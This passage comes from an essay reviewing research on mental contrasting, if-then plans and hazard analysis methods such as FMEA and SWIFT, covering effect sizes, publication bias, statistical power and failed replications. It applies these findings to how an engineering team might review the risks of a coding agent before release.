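If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, an effect of that size (g = 0.336) means that a randomly chosen person who learned MCII has a 59% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person from the control group. The chance would be 50% if the exercise did nothing, and 68% with Gollwitzer and Sheeran's effect of 0.65. This probability is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of g divided by the square root of 2. For g = 0.336, that dividing point is 0.336/1.414, or 0.24.

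Wang and colleagues also checked for publication bias. When they plotted the studies by size and result, the small ones clustered on the favourable side, as they would if small studies with poor results had gone unpublished. A statistical test confirmed the imbalance. A method called trim-and-fill estimated that eight studies were missing, and adding estimated results for them lowered the average effect to 0.242. With that effect, a random person who used the technique has a 57% chance of doing better than a random person who didn't, down from 59%.

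Wang and colleagues still conclude that bias is not much of a problem, partly because five unpublished theses did not differ significantly from the published studies. But the theses averaged 0.27 and the published studies 0.40, and a comparison with only five theses could easily miss a real difference. Part of the imbalance could be explained without bias, since teaching MCII face to face worked better (0.47) than handing people a document or a web page (0.28), and researchers can only teach a small number of people face to face. Even so, 0.24 is a safer figure to plan with than 0.34, and it may still be too high, because two very large online trials, which supplied 87% of all participants, found effects of 0.09 and 0.06.

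Wang and colleagues describe all 24 outcomes as behaviour change. Fifteen relied entirely on self-reports, seven on objective records such as attendance, and two on both. None was a measure of whether people discovered obstacles.

This is a missed opportunity, because everyone who does MCII has to name an obstacle, and a judge could have rated its quality. Wang and colleagues point out that people may choose their obstacles badly, and suspect this is one reason MCII works less well when delivered through a document than by an experimenter in person. If they are right, the quality of the obstacle matters a good deal.

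### Mental contrasting in company

Some researchers do write that mental contrasting "helps people to detect obstacles" (*The Self-Regulation of Conformity*). The paper's example is someone who wants to solve a tricky problem while friends insist on a different answer, and the obstacle is the urge to give in. That person surely knows about the urge already, so "detect" means something like recognising that it is an obstacle.

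That could still be useful in a risk meeting. An engineer who thinks the coding agent's log files are unsafe, and expects her colleagues to disagree, might use the exercise beforehand to prepare to speak up. The evidence for this is thin. One of the studies that Wang and colleagues pooled examined conformity in 163 adults. The effect size was g = 0.30, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.60, so the exercise may have had no effect.

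Mental contrasting may also change how people respond to negative feedback. In *Mental Contrasting and the Self-Regulation of Responding to Negative Feedback*, Kappes, Oettingen and Pak (2012) found in four studies that it helped people take in criticism relevant to their goal, turn it into plans, and still think of themselves as competent. These effects depended on how likely people thought they were to succeed. An engineer who gets a worrying test report about the agent will therefore probably read it more carefully after the exercise if she believes the problem is fixable. If she doesn't, the exercise may make her more likely to put the report aside.

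*Mental contrasting promotes effective self‐regulation for the benefits of groups* (Kim, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2025) tested for the same pattern when the goal was to help a group. In three experiments, people thought about what they could contribute to their family and friends, a team at work or a sports team. Some contrasted the good future with an obstacle, while others "indulged", or only imagined the good future. The researchers measured contributions a week later, or three weeks later for the sports teams. People with higher hopes of making a successful contribution gave more if they had contrasted, but hopes made no difference among those who had indulged.

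Oettingen's theory seems to hold in real workplace teams, which is a new finding. But the exercise leads some people to contribute less, and they may include a reviewer who has come to believe that nobody acts on her safety reviews. A company should especially want to keep her engaged. The study also compared the exercise with indulging, so we can't tell whether it helps a team more than an ordinary meeting would, and it measured how much people contributed, not what problems they noticed.

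It is unclear how likely people are to give up in practice. Participants rated their chances of success in nine of the studies that Wang and colleagues pooled. The effect was 0.48 in the studies with lower ratings and 0.30 in those with higher ratings, the reverse of what the theory predicts, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Even the lower average ratings were above the middle of the scale, because most researchers had told people to pick a feasible goal. A goal such as "no customer ever loses data" is less feasible than the goals people were told to pick.

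Negotiation is closer to discovery because each side has to find out what the other cares about. Kirk, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2011), in *Mental contrasting promotes integrative bargaining*, had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a car. Beforehand, some of them contrasted a successful agreement with the reality of bargaining. This helped pairs with integrative bargaining, the search for a deal that suits both sides. However, a buyer and a seller each know that the other has something to hide, while a team can't assume that a new AI system has anything hidden to find.

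### The event preview and the number of teams a study needs

The event preview is meant to be a team version of mental contrasting. *Tackling upcoming projects* reports an experiment in which 119 teams of three tried to solve a fictional murder by working through 20 riddles and puzzles within a time limit. Before starting, 56 of the teams spent five to seven minutes discussing five questions: what they expected of the task, what results they had in mind, what could help, what could get in the way, and what their plan was. The other 63 teams did no preview. The preview teams solved an average of 9.20 puzzles and the others 8.03, an effect size of 0.39. The p-value was .037, meaning that if the preview had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

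Only the fourth question is about obstacles, so the extra puzzle or so per team may have come from one of the other four. It may also have come from spending a few minutes talking before the start, since the researchers describe no matching discussion for the other teams. The preview teams handed in notes of their discussions, which could have revealed more, but the researchers used them only to check that each team had done the exercise. They did not count the obstacles in the notes or compare them with whatever later held the team up.

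(The researchers also excluded three teams whose notes were missing or too short. Only preview teams had to submit notes, so this removed careless teams from one side of the comparison, though three is too few to matter much.)

Preview teams also rated their communication as more open, at 4.56 on a five-point scale against 4.41. The published effect size of 0.57 seems to be a mistake. It depends on a standard deviation of 0.05 for the preview teams, which is hard to reconcile with the standard deviation of 0.39 for all teams, and the test statistic implies an effect size of about 0.39. The volunteers had formed their own teams, mostly with people they knew, and both groups' ratings were close to the top of the scale.

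How far to trust the result on puzzles depends on the experiment's statistical power, which is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. When they compare two groups of equal size by the usual 5% standard, the number they need in each group is about

15.7 / d²

The 15.7 is twice the square of 1.96 + 0.84. A difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all studies would fall short of significance by chance. A true effect 0.84 standard errors larger raises the chance of a significant result from 50% to 80%. Because the formula divides by the square of d, an effect half as large needs four times as many teams.

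For a d of 0.39, the formula gives about 103 teams per group. The event-preview experiment had 56 and 63, so its power was only about 56% even if 0.39 is exactly right. If the true effect is 0.2, the formula gives about 390 teams per group, and the experiment had roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting the effect.

Low power also makes positive results misleading. With 119 teams, the observed effect had to reach about 0.36 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, any significant result from this experiment would overstate it by at least 80%. The confidence interval around the 0.39 estimate runs from about 0.03 to 0.75, so the benefit could be negligible or very large for a seven-minute exercise.

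### Facts that only one person knows

People can find some failure modes only by combining what they know. Suppose one engineer on the coding-agent team knows that the agent repeats any command that times out. Another knows that a certain customer's billing database times out most nights. A third knows that running that customer's payment command twice charges people twice. None of them has reason to worry until they hear from the other two.

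Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which a group has to choose among several options. Each member gets some facts that everybody has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts favour the wrong option, so the group can identify the best one only by combining all its facts. Groups do very badly at this. They dwell on what they all knew beforehand and tend to ignore a new fact even after somebody has mentioned it.

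Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2014), in *A Self-regulation Perspective on Hidden-profile Problems*, tested whether an if-then plan would help. Participants planned to review the advantages of the other options again when they took the decision sheet to note their choice. Control participants wrote down the same intention without tying it to a moment. The comparison is unusually fair because both groups had the same good advice.

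In the first experiment, 51 students worked alone. Each read part of the information about three job applicants, then watched an animated discussion on a computer. The discussion covered every fact, including those the student had not seen. Of the students with a plan, 48% chose the best applicant, compared with 18% of the others. Both groups spent about the same time reading the discussion, so the planners seem to have made better use of the information.

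The second experiment used real discussions, which were much harder. In it, 28 groups of three students made three hidden-profile decisions each. The groups with a plan got 5 of their 42 decisions right, and the control groups got none. The difference is statistically significant, but 12% is still very low. In a pilot test where every group member had all the facts, 80% of groups chose correctly.

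The groups with a plan may also have started with an advantage by chance. In nine of these 14 groups, somebody favoured the right option before at least one of the discussions, compared with four of the 14 control groups. This difference was not significant either, but there were only five correct decisions, so a few people who happened to be right at the outset could account for much of the result.

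Recordings of the discussions show that the plan made groups go back over what they had heard. Groups with the plan reviewed 31% of the best option's previously unshared advantages that had come up, compared with 20% in the control groups. Groups in both conditions mentioned about 21 of the 45 available facts, so the plan did not bring out more of them.

Such a plan would help with the double-charging problem only after all three engineers had spoken. The coding-agent team could first hold a premortem to get them talking, and add a plan for the end of the meeting: "When we are about to sign off the release, then we will go through the reasons that only one person gave." Thürmer and colleagues did not test this combination.

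In 2020, Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer reviewed experiments on plans that begin with "we". They concluded that teams with such plans consistently made more informed decisions when information was split among people or arrived at different times, and also acted better on their decisions under strong social pressure. The reviewers developed much of this method themselves. The five correct decisions out of 42 also suggest that more informed decisions can still often be wrong.

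### Plans to stop and think

Finding a failure mode is of little use if the team carries on after noticing its first signs. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for people's tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because they chose it or have already spent a lot on it. A team that has promised a release date could easily do this.

The wording of an if-then plan can make a large difference to how people respond to bad feedback. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which people chose a strategy for answering knowledge questions and then received fake scores. Some had planned to switch strategy if they got disappointing feedback, and others had planned to think about how things had been going. After a bad overall score, the first group switched even if their recent answers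 had been improving, while the second group switched only if their recent answers had been getting worse.

Both kinds of plan are useful in a release. "If the agent deletes a record without approval, then I will shut it off" makes sense because a delay could do much more harm than a mistaken shutdown. For an alarm that is usually false, a better plan ends with "then I will look at the last hour of the log."

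Doerflinger and colleagues tested the most general of these if-then plans: "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!" In their first experiment, 83 students played the finance chief of a company. They gave €10 million to one of two divisions, saw five years of results, and then divided another €8 million between the two. Students with the plan tended to put less money into their original choice whatever the results had been, as the researchers acknowledge. The plan should have had this effect only after bad results. A release team that reacted the same way would hold back sound releases as well as unsound ones.

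The other two experiments used a card game based on poker, with 40 rounds and real money. Players could pay to see each new card or drop out and lose what they had put in. In the first, the 63 players had planned either to deliberate or to "decide quickly and spontaneously". The deliberators' decisions followed the odds more closely, and they dropped out sooner as their chances got worse. But this is a weak test of planning to deliberate, because the comparison group had planned to be hasty.

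The last experiment, with 102 players, therefore added a group with no plan, whose results fell between those of the other two groups. The deliberators again followed the odds more closely than the hasty players (p = .048). Doerflinger and colleagues report no direct test of the deliberators against the players with no plan, and the published figures suggest that difference would not have been significant. They still count the experiment as evidence that a plan to deliberate is better than no plan. The deliberators took an average of 3.4 seconds per decision, only slightly longer than the 3.2 seconds taken by players without a plan.

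A more specific instruction may work better. In another study they describe, groups of people played city councillors who had to decide repeatedly how much to spend on building a kindergarten. Groups that planned to judge the project each time as neutral observers, with no responsibility for the earlier decisions, were less inclined to keep paying for it when it was failing. For the coding agent, the plan could be "If we are about to decide on the release, then we will judge the agent as if another company had built it." However, the kindergarten was imaginary, and the participants had no bonuses that depended on opening it on time.

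### When a situation only looks familiar

People with an if-then plan may miss whatever it leaves out, as the listeners for "Laura" and "mouse" did. They may also carry out the plan when they shouldn't. Bieleke, Legrand and colleagues examined what happens when a situation resembles the one in the plan but calls for another response (*More than planned*, 2018).

Their participants sorted geometric shapes as fast as possible by pressing one of two keys. Everyone paid special attention to one shape. Some had only the goal of sorting it quickly, and others had the plan "If I see [this shape], then I'll press [this key] as quickly as possible". In the third and hardest experiment, the shapes stood for road signs, and the right key depended on both outline and filling. Empty rectangles and filled triangles went with one key, and filled rectangles and empty triangles with the other. A person whose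 plan was about an empty rectangle would therefore also see filled rectangles, which looked much the same but needed the opposite key.

The planners sorted the sign named in their plan about 11% faster, and they were also faster with similar signs that needed the same key. But they made more mistakes with similar signs that needed the other key, an effect equivalent to a fall in accuracy from 90% to about 83%. They also made more mistakes with signs that looked different but needed the planned key, perhaps because learning one connection had left them less attention for the rest. The experiment showed no harm for signs that differed in both respects.

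This evidence comes mostly from one experiment in which 80 young women did a keyboard task. In the first two experiments, most differences between participants who made plans and the others were not significant. In the second, the plan did not clearly improve performance even on the shape it named. Bieleke and colleagues think the second task was too easy and the sample too small, which is plausible, but they then made the task harder to find a difference.

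The same tendency can be useful. Bieleke and colleagues cite a study of drivers who made if-then plans to avoid speeding. A plan for what to do after being stuck behind a slow vehicle also helped after they had been stuck in stationary traffic, where the same response was right. It did not help when traffic lights turned red.

An if-then plan could cause harm when the same alarm has different causes. Suppose an engineer on night duty has the plan "If the agent's error rate jumps, then I will restart it", which has worked several times when the agent ran out of memory. One night the error rate jumps because the agent is halfway through moving a customer's records to a new database. Restarting it now would leave some records in the old database, some in the new one and perhaps a few in neither. Because the alarm is the same as before and practice has made her quick to respond, she might restart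 the agent before checking the cause.

If somebody on the team has thought of the half-finished data move, she could use a more careful plan, such as "If the error rate jumps, then I will check whether a data move is running before I restart anything."

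## Replications and large field trials of mental contrasting and if-then plans

Gollwitzer, Oettingen or both co-wrote most of the studies of mental contrasting and if-then plans described so far. They invented the techniques, so they are probably the people best able to make them work, but they also have the most reason to hope for positive results. Other researchers have since tested both techniques, often with many more participants, and have mostly found much smaller effects.

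### The SCORE project

The SCORE project (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) examined how far readers can trust published social science. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded it, and 865 researchers took part (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). For the replication part, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues retested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018 (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). On their main measure, a replication succeeded if its result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. By that measure, 49.3% of all the papers and 49.0% of the psychology papers replicated.

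The replications found smaller effects than the original studies. In psychology, the median correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.11, which is equivalent to a fall in d from about 0.61 to 0.22 for an experiment with two equal groups. Small samples don't explain the failed replications, because the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one.

Tyner and colleagues point out that some of the shrinkage was inevitable because they retested only positive results, including some that were positive by chance. The success rate also depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 definitions. The highest figure came from pooling each replication with the original study, so it is not an independent check.

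(People who tried to forecast which claims would replicate were right about three times in four. So experts can anticipate some failures fairly well, at least when the failure is that of someone else's study.)

### The failed replication of Kappes and colleagues

One of the 164 papers, *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality* (2012), concerns obstacles. Kappes, Singmann and Oettingen concluded that mental contrasting changes behaviour by linking the obstacle, in memory, to the action that overcomes it. (This is a different paper from the one on negative feedback, which Kappes and Oettingen published with another colleague the same year.) If the release lead has contrasted her wish with her habit of approving requests unread when she is tired, then feeling tired should by itself remind her to hand the request to a colleague, as an if-then plan would, even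 though she never wrote one.

The theory predicts that mental contrasting creates a strong link in people who expect to succeed and a weak one in people who don't. Kappes and colleagues tested this in two studies and reported that contrasting created strong links when expectations were high.

Psychologists can measure such links without asking people about them. Kappes and Oettingen (2014) used lexical decision tasks to study a related link, between the future people wish for and the reality that stands in its way. In these tasks, people see strings of letters and press a key to show whether each one is a real word. They recognise "nurse" sooner if they have just seen "doctor", so the time saved indicates how closely two ideas are connected.

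Milyavskaya and colleagues carried out the SCORE replication of the 2012 paper. FORRT's entry in an online atlas of replications lists the attempt as failed. Among people with low expectations, those who had done mental contrasting did not differ significantly from a control group whose exercise was irrelevant to the goal (t(306) = -0.96, p = .339). The difference between the groups was slightly smaller than its standard error.

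The 306 implies roughly 310 participants. If they were split evenly between two groups, and "low" meant one standard deviation below average, as is common in this kind of analysis, the replication had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45. It could easily have missed an effect of 0.2.

The claim that failed is the part of the theory about pessimists. The comparison does not bear on the strong link that Kappes and colleagues reported in optimists, and it measured associations in memory rather than later behavior. No one checked whether participants had picked the most important obstacle, so the result is not evidence for or against whether the exercise helps people find failure modes.

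The failure is, if anything, mildly good news for safety work, because it leaves slightly less reason to fear that mental contrasting will make a pessimistic release lead give up on preventing data loss. The meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues also weakens this concern, but the results of Kim and colleagues on contributions to teams and families support it, so the question remains open.

In the theory's defense, *Mental contrasting and energization transfer to low expectancy tasks* (2023) reports that "numerous studies" have found that effort follows expectations after mental contrasting. Tyner and colleagues also write that a single failed replication does not justify concluding that the original research was wrong. Still, a long run of successes is weaker evidence if failed studies went unpublished, and other papers have relied heavily on the 2012 result. Sevincer, Tessman and Oettingen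 (2018) cite it to explain how mental contrasting works. *Promoting the Self-Regulation of Stress in Health Care Providers* relies on the same links, arguing that if-then plans should complement mental contrasting because they strengthen those links further. The combination may still work, but this explanation of why it works is now less secure.

A failed replication also differs from a retraction, like those of Sanna's papers on hindsight, because it does not imply that anybody did anything wrong.

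### From three online courses to 247

Massive open online courses are a good place to test planning exercises. Most people who intend to finish a course don't, the platform records who finishes, and researchers can randomly assign thousands of students at almost no cost.

Yeomans and Reich (2017) studied three Harvard courses in *Planning Prompts Increase and Forecast Course Completion in Massive Open Online Courses*. At the start, some students answered open-ended questions about their plans for the course. These students were 29% more likely to finish it and 40% more likely to pay for a certificate. The 29% is a relative gain, so if 20 in every 100 students would have finished without the questions, about 26 would finish with them.

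In the same year, René Kizilcec and Geoffrey Cohen published two experiments that tested MCII as a short writing activity. Stanford News (2017) reports that the activity had no substantive effect across the whole data set. They then divided the learners by culture. In individualist countries, where people tend to put personal goals ahead of group goals, learners who did the activity were 32% more likely to finish in the first experiment and 15% more likely in the second. In collectivist countries it made no difference. The largest gain, 78%, was among learners in individualist countries whose obstacles were easy to overcome, such as work or family obligations.

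The second experiment makes a fluke somewhat less likely, though its gain was half that of the first. The 78% figure deserves more suspicion because it comes from dividing the learners twice. A researcher who tries ten independent ways of dividing people, none of which matters, has a 40% chance of getting at least one significant result. This division makes sense, since mental contrasting is supposed to help with obstacles that people can overcome, but the result needed to be confirmed in a new trial.

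*Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* (Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues, 2020) reports a later and far larger trial. It tested planning prompts and other short exercises over two and a half years, on about a quarter of a million students in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. The researchers expected medium-to-large effects, but the planning exercises made students more active in the first few weeks without raising the share who finished. Yeomans was also on the team, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the result. Kizilcec and colleagues conclude that using such exercises in many different courses can cut their average effect by an order of magnitude.

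Justin Reich told EdSurge that the team had expected to spend six to nine months on the study, repeat the earlier result, "and be heroes" (Young, 2020, *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*). The extra activity lasted a week or two, so the researchers would have reported a success if they had stopped measuring after two weeks. A release lead who resolves to read every command before approving it should therefore check whether she is still doing so in the third month, when the resolution is no longer new.

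*System-, teacher-, and student-level interventions for improving participation in online learning* (Asanov, Asanov and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 11,834 students in Ecuador whose online lessons were part of their schooling. Some were asked to plan when they would study and to share the plan with someone at home. The plan raised study time by an estimated 0.043 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about -0.02 to 0.10) and had no measurable effect on knowledge, where the estimate was 0.008. This may be partly because there was little room for improvement, since the average student in the control group completed 23.6 of the 27 lessons.

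Supervision did help in Ecuador. In another part of the study, education ministry staff received weekly reports on some schools, while at other schools only the teachers saw the figures. After 11 weeks, pupils at the schools the ministry monitored scored 0.126 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test, at a cost of less than 60 cents per pupil. The result may not carry over to a software company, but if unread approvals are the problem, a manager who checks the approval log every Friday may achieve more than the lead's private plan.

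### Gyms and offices

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of simple implementation intentions*, ran the most informative of the negative trials because they could tell whether people had taken the planning seriously. They recruited 877 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Half marked on a form the day and hour of every visit they planned for the next two weeks. The other half marked the visits they remembered making in the previous two weeks. The gym's check-in system counted the actual visits.

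The planners went 2.3 times on average and the others 2.6. After adjusting for differences such as earlier attendance, Carrera and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than 2%.

Planning did not increase total attendance, but members were more than twice as likely to turn up on days they had planned to go as on other days. They had planned to go on days when they were likely to go anyway. Without a control group, planning could easily have seemed to double attendance. An AI company could make the same mistake if it checked only whether its engineers followed their plans.

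The members also planned far too much, 7.04 visits on average against the 2.33 they made.

Carrera and colleagues contrast their result with several large trials in which planning helped people do something once, such as vote, get a flu shot or go for a screening test. The largest, on voting, had 287,228 participants. In the flu-shot trial, people who wrote down a date and a time were more likely to get vaccinated, but writing down only a date had no effect. Prompting people to plan helped only at sites that offered the vaccine on a single day. At sites that offered it on several days, people could go later, as they can with a gym.

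This distinction is useful for a release team. Restoring a backup from scratch before the release is a single act with a deadline, and the team can schedule it for Tuesday at ten. Reading every command before approving it is more like going to the gym, because the lead must do it hundreds of times and no single occasion seems to matter much.

An office trial of the full MCII exercise also had mixed results. In *Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, Sonnentag, Völker and Koch randomly assigned 336 working adults to a control group or to an online MCII session about physical activity, followed by a short refresher each morning for ten workdays. Everyone recorded their exercise in a daily diary. The refreshers predicted more activity on the same day, but the control group reported more activity after work than the MCII group.

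Sonnentag and colleagues suspect that the diary itself reminded the control group to exercise, and that the whole programme was too burdensome for people with jobs. The refreshers may have helped, or people may have been more willing to do them on mornings when they already intended to exercise.

Reminders alone can change behaviour. *Experimental evidence of limited attention at the gym* reports that short weekly emails raised visits by 13% among people who had recently bought an annual membership. The equivalent for the coding agent is a warning that appears whenever the agent asks to delete something, so the lead doesn't have to remember a plan she made in March.

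Marginal Revolution's *Is it worthwhile to teach self-regulation?* (2022) quotes the results of a more successful trial, a randomised study in which first graders were taught a short unit based on MCII as part of their normal lessons. Their impulse control improved, and they made lasting gains in academic skills. This is the best evidence that MCII can work outside the laboratory, though teaching six-year-olds in class is very different from having adults fill in a web page once.

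Kim, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2024), in *Mental contrasting of a negative future facilitates COVID-19 preventative behaviors*, report positive results from two randomised trials of a version of mental contrasting that starts from a bad future instead of a wish, which makes it more like a premortem. But governments had already told everybody how to avoid the virus, so participants did not need to discover what could go wrong or how to prevent it.

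### How small studies can add up to a wrong average

A worked example shows how far publication bias can push up an average like Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 0.65 for if-then plans.

Suppose an exercise has a true effect of 0.1, and 100 laboratories each test it with 30 people in each of two groups. The standard error of each estimate is the square root of 2/30, or about 0.26, so an estimate must reach about 0.51 to be statistically significant. Only about six laboratories will reach that threshold, by chance, and their estimates will average about 0.62. The other 94 estimates will average about 0.07.

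Now suppose journals publish all six successes but only one in ten of the rest. The literature then consists of 15 studies with an average effect of just under 0.3, about three times the true effect of 0.1. A standard 95% confidence interval around that average would run from roughly 0.15 to 0.4, which excludes the true effect. More studies selected in the same way would narrow the interval without moving it closer to 0.1.

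A trial with 5,000 people in each group has a standard error of 0.02, and its estimate will nearly always fall between 0.06 and 0.14. Journals will probably publish the trial whatever the result because it cost so much to run. The result will look like a failed replication of the literature, even though nobody cheated.

A pilot study can overstate an effect even without publication bias, because researchers scale up the exercise that did best in a few courses, and the best of several results is usually partly luck. Yeomans and Reich's 29% came from three courses.

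But the true effect can also shrink. An experimenter who sits with each student can explain the exercise and notice when someone has picked an unsuitable obstacle, which a web page can't do. That would explain why Wang and colleagues found larger effects for MCII taught face to face, but those studies were also the small ones, so luck and selective publication could produce the same gap. Separating the two explanations would require a large trial that randomly assigns people to a teacher or a web page.

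### Do the defenders' replies hold up?

People who believe in planning have several explanations for the disappointing trials, and some are better than others.

One possible explanation is that participants did not care enough about the goal. *Promoting the Self-Regulation of Stress in Health Care Providers* describes commitment to the goal as a prerequisite for if-then plans to work, and many people who sign up for a free online course are only browsing. Independent evidence for a similar idea comes from *Scaling Nudges*, in which Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) analysed 123 randomised trials of nudges (small changes meant to steer people's choices) with more than 20 million participants, and ran two vaccination trials of their own. Nudges tended to work less well on people who were unlikely to take the encouraged action in the first place than on people who were moderately likely to.

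The gym trial does not fit this explanation well. The members had already joined a gym and planned three times as many visits as they made, so they probably did not lack ambition. About half thought that planning would or might help them go more often, but it did not help that half either.

More important for safety, effects in *Scaling Nudges* looked smaller when researchers measured an outcome broadly, because a broad measure picks up substitution, where people do more of one thing and less of another. If the release lead follows a plan to read every command that deletes records, but makes up the time by skimming the commands that change permissions, a count of carefully read deletions will show a success while the customers are no safer. The company should instead count all the risky commands she approves unread.

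Defenders also object that many field trials did not use real if-then plans, since an open question about someone's study plans may not produce one. Cho, Tao and colleagues (2024) read 650 plans from 15 online courses for *Which planning tactics predict online course completion?* Only 25% of the learners had named a time of day. Learners who did were more likely to finish. Cho and colleagues suggest that variation in how specific plans are may help explain the mixed results at scale. That may be right, but people who write "weekdays at 7 p.m." are probably better organised to begin with.

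Carrera's gym members had to pick an hour as well as a day, but went no more often. A strict defender of if-then plans could answer that ticking a box for Tuesday at six is not the same as saying, "If it is six on Tuesday, then I will go to the gym."

That answer doesn't work against *The Best Laid Plans* (Sas, Hamilton and Hagger, 2022). Its experiment was based on the laboratory study in which people with an if-then plan were faster to press a button for a particular number. The 142 students had to press a key for numbers and do nothing for letters. Some wrote a plan to respond faster to the number 5, recited it five times, recalled it for the experimenter and recited it five more times. The others only wrote the number down five times. The plan had no significant effect on reaction times.

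The same experiment is evidence against the claim that plans fail for lack of rehearsal, because participants recited their plans ten times, more than most engineers would tolerate. The claim is otherwise reasonable, since Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when people rehearsed. However, Sas and colleagues, who registered their hypotheses in advance, recruited only 142 people instead of the planned 200 and changed their analysis as a result. With about 71 people in each group, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.47. They would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.65, but could have missed one of 0.2. Pressing a key may also be so easy that a plan doesn't help.

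The last explanation is that the effect depends on context, so an exercise may work in some places and not in others. Reich and Kizilcec themselves favour this explanation, but anyone can offer it after any failure. Kizilcec told Young that teachers have long objected to general findings by saying their own classroom is different, and that researchers who accept this too readily can end up discarding all the science.

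Context is a useful explanation only if researchers name the conditions that matter before they see the data, as Kizilcec and colleagues did. They registered new hypotheses between waves of their large trial and found some conditions that mattered. For example, exercises linking a course to students' own values raised completion in developing countries, but only in courses where those students had been falling behind. However, when they used machine learning to choose an exercise for each student, they found minimal evidence that it helped. Context probably does matter, but nobody can yet say in advance where a planning exercise will work.

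A company that wants to know whether an if-then plan works for its own engineers would do well to test it. A coding agent may request hundreds of approvals a week, and the software can record how long each command stayed open before a reviewer approved it. The company could give the plan to a random half of its reviewers and compare the two groups in the first and twelfth weeks.

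## How much hazard analysis misses in hospitals and engineering

An if-then plan can only guard against a failure that somebody has already thought of. Hospitals, weapons programmes and chemical plants look for possible failures using hazard analysis, which takes much longer than a premortem. Researchers have compared two teams' hazard lists for the same system and checked lists against real incidents, which they have hardly ever done for premortems. In hospitals, two competent teams shared only about a third of their items, and careful lists missed roughly a third or more of the incidents that staff reported.

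### FMEA and SWIFT

The best-known method is failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. PSQH's *Healthcare FMEA in the Veterans Health Administration* traces it to a 1949 US military manual. NASA adopted it for the Apollo missions, carmakers after Ford's trouble with the Pinto, and hospitals later.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the usual steps of failure mode and effects analysis. An organisation chooses a risky process and brings together people from each profession involved in it. They draw the process as a flowchart and write down how each step could fail, why, and with what effect. They then score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. Finally, the team recommends changes.

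For the coding agent, the chart might list six steps: the customer connects a database, the agent reads it, the agent proposes a command, a person approves the command, the agent runs it, and someone checks the result. At the approval step, "the reviewer approves a command without reading it" might score 8 for severity, 6 for probability and 7 for detection. Multiplied together, these give 336 out of a possible 1,000. The team would then look for other ways approval could fail before moving to the next step.

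The multiplication is the weakest part of the method. Shebl and her colleagues explain that the scores are only ranks, so an 8 is not twice as bad as a 4, and multiplying ranks produces odd results. Raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points if the other two scores are both 8, but raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 24 if the other two are 3 and 8.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) shows that multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection can put a severe failure near the bottom of the list. At an English cancer centre, calling the wrong patient for radiotherapy scored 10 for severity but only 2 for each of the other factors, so its product was 40 and it ranked 31st out of 36. Positioning a patient less than 5 millimetres off scored 252 and ranked fourth.

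According to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)*, teams using this hospital version of the method read a hazard score from a table instead of multiplying, and use a decision tree to choose which failures to analyse further.

The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, is quicker. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT* guide recommends a team of four to eight people. They divide the system into fairly large sections and consider each under headings such as human error, equipment malfunction and emergencies. Under each heading, they first ask as many "what if" questions as they can without stopping to answer them. The leader then introduces a checklist based on past accidents and standards. The guide advises against using it sooner, because people may treat it as a cheat sheet and stop thinking. The team then answers each question,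 noting the consequences, the existing safeguards and any recommendation. In the guide's example of refuelling one ship from another, someone asks what happens if the operator connects the hose to the wrong tank. The tank may overflow, and the only safeguard is the operator's training, so the team recommends an independent check.

Both methods work forward from the system to the harm, while a premortem works back from the harm. In SWIFT, people also ask what *might* happen, the kind of question that drew less specific explanations in the 1989 experiment on prospective hindsight. But hazard analysis makes people look at steps that nobody is worried about. The coding-agent team could easily finish a premortem without anyone mentioning what happens when an approval request arrives and no reviewer is on duty. In an FMEA, they would at least reach that step, though they might still overlook the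 problem.

Such thorough analysis takes a lot of staff time. *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, 2012) found that published hospital FMEAs took an average of eight 90-minute meetings with about eight people, or 96 hours of staff time. Gilmore and Rowbottom needed only 30 hours because one person drafted the chart and the first list. A half-hour premortem with eight people takes four hours of staff time.

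### Two groups at one clinic

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared SWIFT with HFMEA at a London service where pharmacists look after patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A different group of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer tested each method. None of the participants had used either method before. The same experienced facilitators ran both workshops on the same day, and both groups worked from the same diagram of the service. SWIFT took two hours and HFMEA took six, including lunch.

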